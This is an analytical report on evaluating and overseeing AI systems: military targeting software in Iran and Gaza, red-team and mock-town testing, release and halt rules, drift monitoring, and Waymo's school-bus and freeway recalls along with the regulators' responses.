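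Practice appears to lag behind these policies. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest, but the three officials who didn't know about monitoring had probably planned little of it.

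*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. As of April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished (UA.News, *GAO: Pentagon filled only 3 of 10 AI oversight positions*). The developmental test office also had no formally approved AI policy of its own when it wrote the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* page, which refers testers to a guidebook until one is approved.

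More recent orders reduce repeated testing. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth told approving officials to reuse other agencies' test results for counter-drone systems, and to grant interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later he created Project Agincourt to develop a new way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding (Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026)).

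Reusing test results saves time, and delay is dangerous for troops under drone attack. But a test at a remote base provides little evidence of how a system will perform in a city, where it might mistake a delivery drone for an attacker or drop debris on a crowded street. The memo lets the services repeat a safety review after a material change that creates new risk, and they should treat a move into a city as such a change.

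### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

Decision-support software can greatly increase the number of targets that people consider, even though it can't fire a weapon. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003. That comparison measures staffing, not how many of the targets were correct.

The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran in 2026, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Having two people independently spend an hour each checking every target would take about 680 hours of work a day, or 57 people on 12-hour shifts. A large military could staff this, but a team of 20 could not keep up.

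On 28 February a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Critics argue that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. The White House claimed that all the targets in its count were legitimate.

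The reporting on Minab suggests a problem with old data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes a missed note that identified the site as a school, and an ageing target database whose automated replacement is years behind schedule. The GAO had warned in 2020 that the database had deficiencies. The reporting doesn't establish that an AI model chose the school, but it suggests that a more accurate image detector might not have saved it, because correctly detecting a building may not reveal who uses it now.

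Evaluators could have tested for this weakness without any strike. They would add outdated records, such as one that still lists a clinic as the barracks it used to be, to a copy of the database and count how many got through both selection and review. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public maps. That might catch honest mistakes, though anyone who can edit a public map could label a weapons store as a school.

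### Disputed claims about Gaza

The best-known error rate from a recent urban war comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, which interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that Israeli forces used in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army had checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90% of them correct. Some said they then spent around 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

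The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the 90% accuracy rate and the count of 37,000 people marked were both right, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. But the accuracy rate comes from an allegation about an internal check that outsiders haven't seen. That check could only compare Lavender's answers with other intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes. It also wouldn't show which militants the system missed or whether a particular strike was lawful.

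RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that observers quickly compared the American campaign in Iran to Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The comparison is fair with regard to the pace of human review, but there is no public, independently checked error rate for either war.

An army can measure the quality of its review process before a war. Suppose evaluators give reviewers 200 proposed targets, 40 of which the evaluators know are wrong. If reviewers reject 32 of the wrong targets when they have ten minutes per target but only 12 when they have 20 seconds, the faster review lets through 28 wrong targets instead of eight. The evaluators should also count the valid targets that reviewers reject.

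Wrong targets used in testing need to be plausible, because AI errors can be hard to spot. In the Air Force's DASH-2 planning experiment in 2025, AI tools produced more battle plans than people did, and faster, but some contained errors that Breaking Defense (2025) describes as "not blatant but subtle". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target in cloudy weather, an error that a reviewer would have to know both the weapon and the forecast to notice.

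### Mock towns

DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ended in 2021, developed robots for city fighting. Its swarms of small drones and ground vehicles could search and isolate buildings, and teams tested them in a series of field exercises in mock towns at military training sites.

In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one team's swarm commander at the final exercise. They estimated the commander's workload from physiological and other measurements. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. This is useful evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, though the sample is very small. It doesn't show that the commander would have noticed a robot misidentifying a civilian.

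Another DARPA programme, URSA, addressed that problem more directly. It aimed to help ground troops distinguish hostile people from civilians by using drones and ground robots to observe them and, for example, to issue a warning and record their reactions. Because a frightened civilian may run from a talking drone and a trained fighter may stand still, the method's usefulness depends mainly on its error rates, about which DARPA has published little.

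The main advantage of a mock town is that evaluators know which role-players are fighters, where each one was and what the system should have done. They can also jam signals and put decoys on roofs without endangering residents. To cover a larger area, they can link the real exercise to people in simulators and to computer-generated forces, a combination the Pentagon calls live, virtual and constructive testing. The Department of Defense (2026) recommends both this approach and adversarial testing in its companion guidebook on autonomous systems.

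The main weakness of testing with role-players is the small number of people. If a system watches 100 role-players acting as civilians and wrongly flags none of them, the true share of civilians it would wrongly flag could still be as high as 3%. In a district of 50,000 civilians, that is 1,500 people. Having the same 100 role-players walk past 30 times each gives 3,000 observations, but of the same faces, clothes and ways of walking.

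Role-players also know that nobody will shoot them, so they may not act like real residents, who might hide, carry wounded relatives or return to a damaged building for food. Evaluators should recruit new role-players for each trial, include people from the region where the army expects to operate, and vary the layout, as on a closed track.

### Red teams

A red team plays the opponent. It needs time to learn, because a team that gets one attempt cannot represent an enemy who observes the system for months. Evaluators could give the team ten days, show it the results each evening and record how the system's error rate changes. A system whose error rate rises from 5% to 60% has a serious weakness, even if the average over the ten days looks tolerable.

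Testers should try simple tricks as well as sophisticated attacks. RAND's experiments with printed patterns and degraded audio suggest that simple changes can sometimes disrupt a system more. In a city, such tricks might include laundry hung over a vehicle, smoke, false radio traffic or fighters walking with a crowd.

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to build a standing red team with the tools to attack fielded military AI systems through their data, sensors, software and radio links under operational conditions. This would fill a gap, since most published attacks on AI were tried in laboratories. However, a planned red team isn't evidence that any weapon is secure, and details of the weaknesses it finds will probably stay secret.

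A red team's results can't be used to estimate how often a system will fail in a war. If the team defeats the system in eight of 20 attempts, a real enemy could succeed more than 40% of the time, because it would drop the 12 methods that failed. If the team never succeeds, it may have lacked the local knowledge of someone who grew up in the district.

Tests in mock towns and by red teams can justify rejecting a system, or restricting it to certain places and tasks, but they can't establish how many civilians it would endanger in a real city. An army could get a better estimate by running the software in shadow mode, with no connection to any weapon, on reconnaissance footage from the city itself. Analysts would need to check a random sample of its output, including scenes where it flagged nobody. They would also need to report separately every case in which they couldn't determine the truth,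 because the way they count such cases can greatly change the system's apparent accuracy, as with unresolved gunshot alerts.

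## Approving release, watching for failures and checking repairs

After testing, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough to put the system into service. They have to decide again after every major update, including updates meant to repair a fault.

### The release decision

An approval should cover one exact version of a system in one operating domain. The people deciding need at least:

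- that version's results on every test, failures included, next to the pass marks the operator set beforehand
- a fingerprint confirming that the version going into service is the one the evaluators tested
- results from held-out places and seasons that resemble the new domain
- for a fleet, a load test at the planned size
- a list of the remaining known faults, with the restriction or procedure that covers each one

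Someone must also have the power to refuse a release. According to Waymo's recall filings, a Field Safety Committee restricts service and approves urgent fixes, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. The filings don't show who sits on either body or whether one member can block a release. An operator should give a veto to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. Anyone who refuses a release should give a written reason but shouldn't have to prove that the system is dangerous, because the team that wants to launch holds most of the data.

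The right size for a first deployment depends on how quickly the operator can notice a fault and stop. Suppose a hidden fault causes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, each car drives 150 miles a day, and the operator needs two weeks to notice. A fleet of 20 cars would make about four such errors in that time, and a fleet of 800 would make about 168. A police force could similarly start with one camera and a short watchlist.

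The operator should write its halt rules before the launch, when nobody yet has a popular service to defend. These are invented examples for driverless taxis:

| Event | What the operator stops | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|
| A car injures someone and may be at fault | The type of driving involved, across the fleet, within an hour | A finding on the cause, and a tested repair if the car was at fault |
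| Two cars enter closed freeway lanes within 30 days | All driverless freeway trips | A repair that passes its own tests |
| A car passes a stopped school bus | Trips near schools at drop-off and pick-up times | The same |
| More than 5% of cars send no logs for a day | Any expansion of the service | A week of complete logs |

Anyone on duty should be able to trigger a halt, but a restart should require sign-off from the people who approved the release. Unless there is immediate danger, the cars should finish their trips and park, because a fleet that suddenly stops in the road will block the streets.

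### Monitoring for drift

Drift is distribution shift that builds up gradually after release. An operator can look for it in the system's inputs, outputs and errors.

To monitor inputs, the operator compares the current mix of conditions with the mix in the test data. One common measure is the population stability index,

Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e),

where e is the expected share of each condition and a is its actual share. Suppose 70% of the test images showed dry days, 20% dry nights and 10% rain, and this week's shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The index is 0.07 + 0 + 0.22 = 0.29. Banks that use the index on credit models often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. A high value is a reason to test the system again in the rain, but doesn't show that it is making more errors.

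Outputs are also easy to count. If a fleet normally brakes hard for no clear reason four times a week, the operator might set an alarm for any week with ten or more cases and investigate when it triggers. At the normal rate, chance alone would trigger the alarm about once in 120 weeks. The alarm would take three or four weeks on average to trigger if the true rate doubled to eight, and about 12 weeks if it rose to six. To notice small rises sooner, the operator can also keep a running total of the excess over five a week, which tends to grow when the rate stays above five.

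A fall in alerts can be a sign of a fault too. If a gunshot detector's microphones fail, the district will appear to have become quieter. Playing a recorded shot near each microphone every week would reveal the failure.

Operators need ground truth to count a system's errors, and it often comes late and from another organization. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the school district had a record of violations that didn't depend on Waymo. Before launch, operators should arrange to receive such records.

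### How a software update led cars past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces a fault in how its cars do this to its software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Because the release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the way and drive on before the bus retracted its stop arm.

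| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software, which reaches most cars in mid-September | 0 |
| 22 September | First known case of a car driving on too early | 33 |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such cases and find the fault | – |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix | 71 |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet | 77–89 |
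| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | 112 |

Monitoring the inputs would not have revealed this fault, since the buses and streets hadn't changed. Waymo's field monitoring found the 22 September case, but another eight weeks passed before every car had the fix. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Police issued 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault.

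A later fault took longer to fix. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped for an officer directing traffic, then moved off and crashed when other traffic hid the officer. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished in early November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

### Whether the school-bus repair worked

Waymo said the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district reported five more violations that month and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but by 1 December every affected car had it. Austin documented 19 violations in total and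 Atlanta's public schools six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car illegally drove past the extended stop arms. This is the NTSB's preliminary account; the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

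The car had stopped correctly, so it might have passed a test of the driving software alone. The agent made the mistake, but Waymo had designed the car to act on one person's answer. Evaluators could test for this by having agents deliberately give wrong answers and checking whether the car stays stopped when its own cameras show a stop arm.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Doing better than human drivers is therefore a low standard here.

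On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It did so because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the software repair. Opening a query does not establish that the repair failed, and the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

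The repair may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles. If NHTSA counted incidents up to this November, the period after the repair includes about 36 school weeks. At an average of three million miles a week, that is 108 million miles, six times the distance driven with the faulty software. A repair that cut the rate of violations by 80% would therefore still leave slightly more incidents after it than before. But even an 80% cut is not good enough, because the remaining violations endanger children getting off a bus.

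Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, because at the autumn 2025 rate of about one citation per 1.2 million miles, the larger fleet would have received dozens since then. The statement is also consistent with NHTSA's count, because the incidents after the repair may have happened mostly in the winter, and later updates may have improved the cars further.

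But counting citations misses some violations. The first known case, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. Schools also closed for the summer, and until July police in California couldn't cite a driverless car for a moving violation. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally, with or without a citation.

### Repeated entries into freeway construction zones

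Waymo's freeway problem came back after each of several remedies in 2026. The table draws on Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026, as amended on 2 July), and on press accounts of the autumn.

| Date | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
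| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and decided on a recall on 8 June |
| 16–29 June | – | Waymo updated all its driverless cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo reduced the cars' exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three more | On 11 November California barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide |

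Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return of freeway rides in July, perhaps because the service came back gradually. The filing gives 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update. Waymo could have sent only updated cars onto freeways, so the dates don't prove that cars without the update drove there.

Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank, but its description of the defect gives a partial explanation. The cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. Extra pictures of cones would probably help only with the second fault. The filing doesn't give the number of cars with each fault.

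The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, that improvement applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. On 6 November a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. If there were no cones or signs nearby, the improvement may not have applied.

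The day after three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the company's driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed incidents in May. Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

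Eleven incidents in 40 days, after 13 in the spring, are hard to describe as isolated. Waymo could better support the case that they were by publishing how many road closures its cars handled correctly. It reported no collisions or injuries, but cars that enter a closure can endanger the crew working there.

Waymo also extended freeway service to Austin in September, less than three months after the repair. Even if four of the eight incidents happened on 5 and 6 November, at least four came earlier. The invented halt rule above would have suspended the freeway service after the second incident, probably before the cars reached the closure on Route 101.

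Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes on 19 November. According to Rivers, it still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month. It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### A procedure for testing a repair

These cases suggest treating a repair as a new release with some extra tests:

1. **Reproduce the fault in the old software.** If the old version passes the bus in 30 of 100 simulated runs and the new one in none, the repair has changed something. If the old version also passes every run, the test has not recreated the fault. The run has to last until the bus pulls in its stop arm, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the school-bus fault.
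2. **Test variations that the repair team didn't use.** Another team should write these. For school buses, they might include a bus on the far side of the road, a two-minute wait, an impatient driver behind and a wrong answer from remote assistance. For freeways, they should include closures without cones, such as a police traffic break.
3. **Rerun the earlier tests.** The August 2025 release changed predictions about other road users and made the cars worse at waiting for school buses. The repair could also cause new problems. A car that gives less weight to getting out of the way may hold up an ambulance, and one that slows whenever it might be near roadworks may brake on an open freeway.
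4. **Release it to a few vehicles.** This can catch obvious side effects but is poor at finding rare faults. If 100 cars drive 150 miles a day for two weeks, they cover 210,000 miles. At the autumn 2025 citation rate, they would have about an 84% chance of getting no citation even without the repair. The operator can learn more by sending these cars, with safety drivers, along school-bus routes in the morning or past scheduled roadworks at night.
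5. **Set the measure of success in advance.** For school buses, it could be fewer than one illegal pass per 1,000 stopped buses, whatever the cause. At the rate assumed earlier, of one stopped bus every 5,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would meet the necessary 3,000 buses in about four weeks of term. If the cars miss the mark, the old restriction returns automatically.

The faulty version may keep driving during the weeks it takes to test a repair, so Waymo had a good reason to hurry in November 2025. An operator can reduce the pressure by keeping its cars away from the hazard until the repair has passed its tests. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off, which would have interrupted local service for a few hours each school day.

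### What regulators can do after release

NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before it goes on the road, so its main powers apply afterwards. It opened a preliminary evaluation of the school-bus incidents on 17 October 2025. On 24 November it emailed Waymo to ask whether the company had stopped driving at school times and developed a fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). It formally demanded information on 3 December. A company can recall its vehicles voluntarily, as Waymo did, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect and the company refuses to issue one.

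For the June freeway recall, NHTSA (2026) also required eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. Such reports usually track how many vehicles have received the remedy. For a fleet that updates over the air, that number soon reaches 100% and doesn't show whether the remedy works. The recall query does examine this, but NHTSA opened it nearly a year after the school-bus repair.

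The NTSB can investigate and recommend changes, but can't order them.

California acted faster because companies need a DMV permit to run driverless cars there. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways six days after the incursion on Route 101. The restriction applies to both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

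On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules that strengthen its oversight of autonomous vehicles. Before applying for deployment, companies must test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles at each stage for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If test vehicles met one stopped school bus every 5,000 miles, they would meet only about ten per stage. The rules also require a safety case, so a strict regulator can ask for more evidence than mileage (Covington, 2026, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*).

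The rules add several powers and duties for cars already in service, which Particle News' *California lets police ticket driverless cars, clears testing for autonomous trucks* summarises:

- Since 1 July, police can issue a company a "notice of noncompliance" when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases.
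- For repeated or serious violations, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size or routes, or suspend or revoke its permit.
- Companies must answer a hotline for first responders within 30 seconds, and their cars must leave an area that officials have closed electronically within two minutes.

Limits on routes are especially useful because they let the regulator stop the dangerous part of a service and leave the rest running. Waymo still offers rides on California's surface streets. The notices should also give the DMV earlier warning of a failed repair, although police must first witness or learn of a violation.

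The DMV will lift the freeway ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not announced how many closures the cars must handle correctly or what failure rate they must stay below. Setting those figures before Waymo submits its results would make it harder to approve another repair that hasn't worked.
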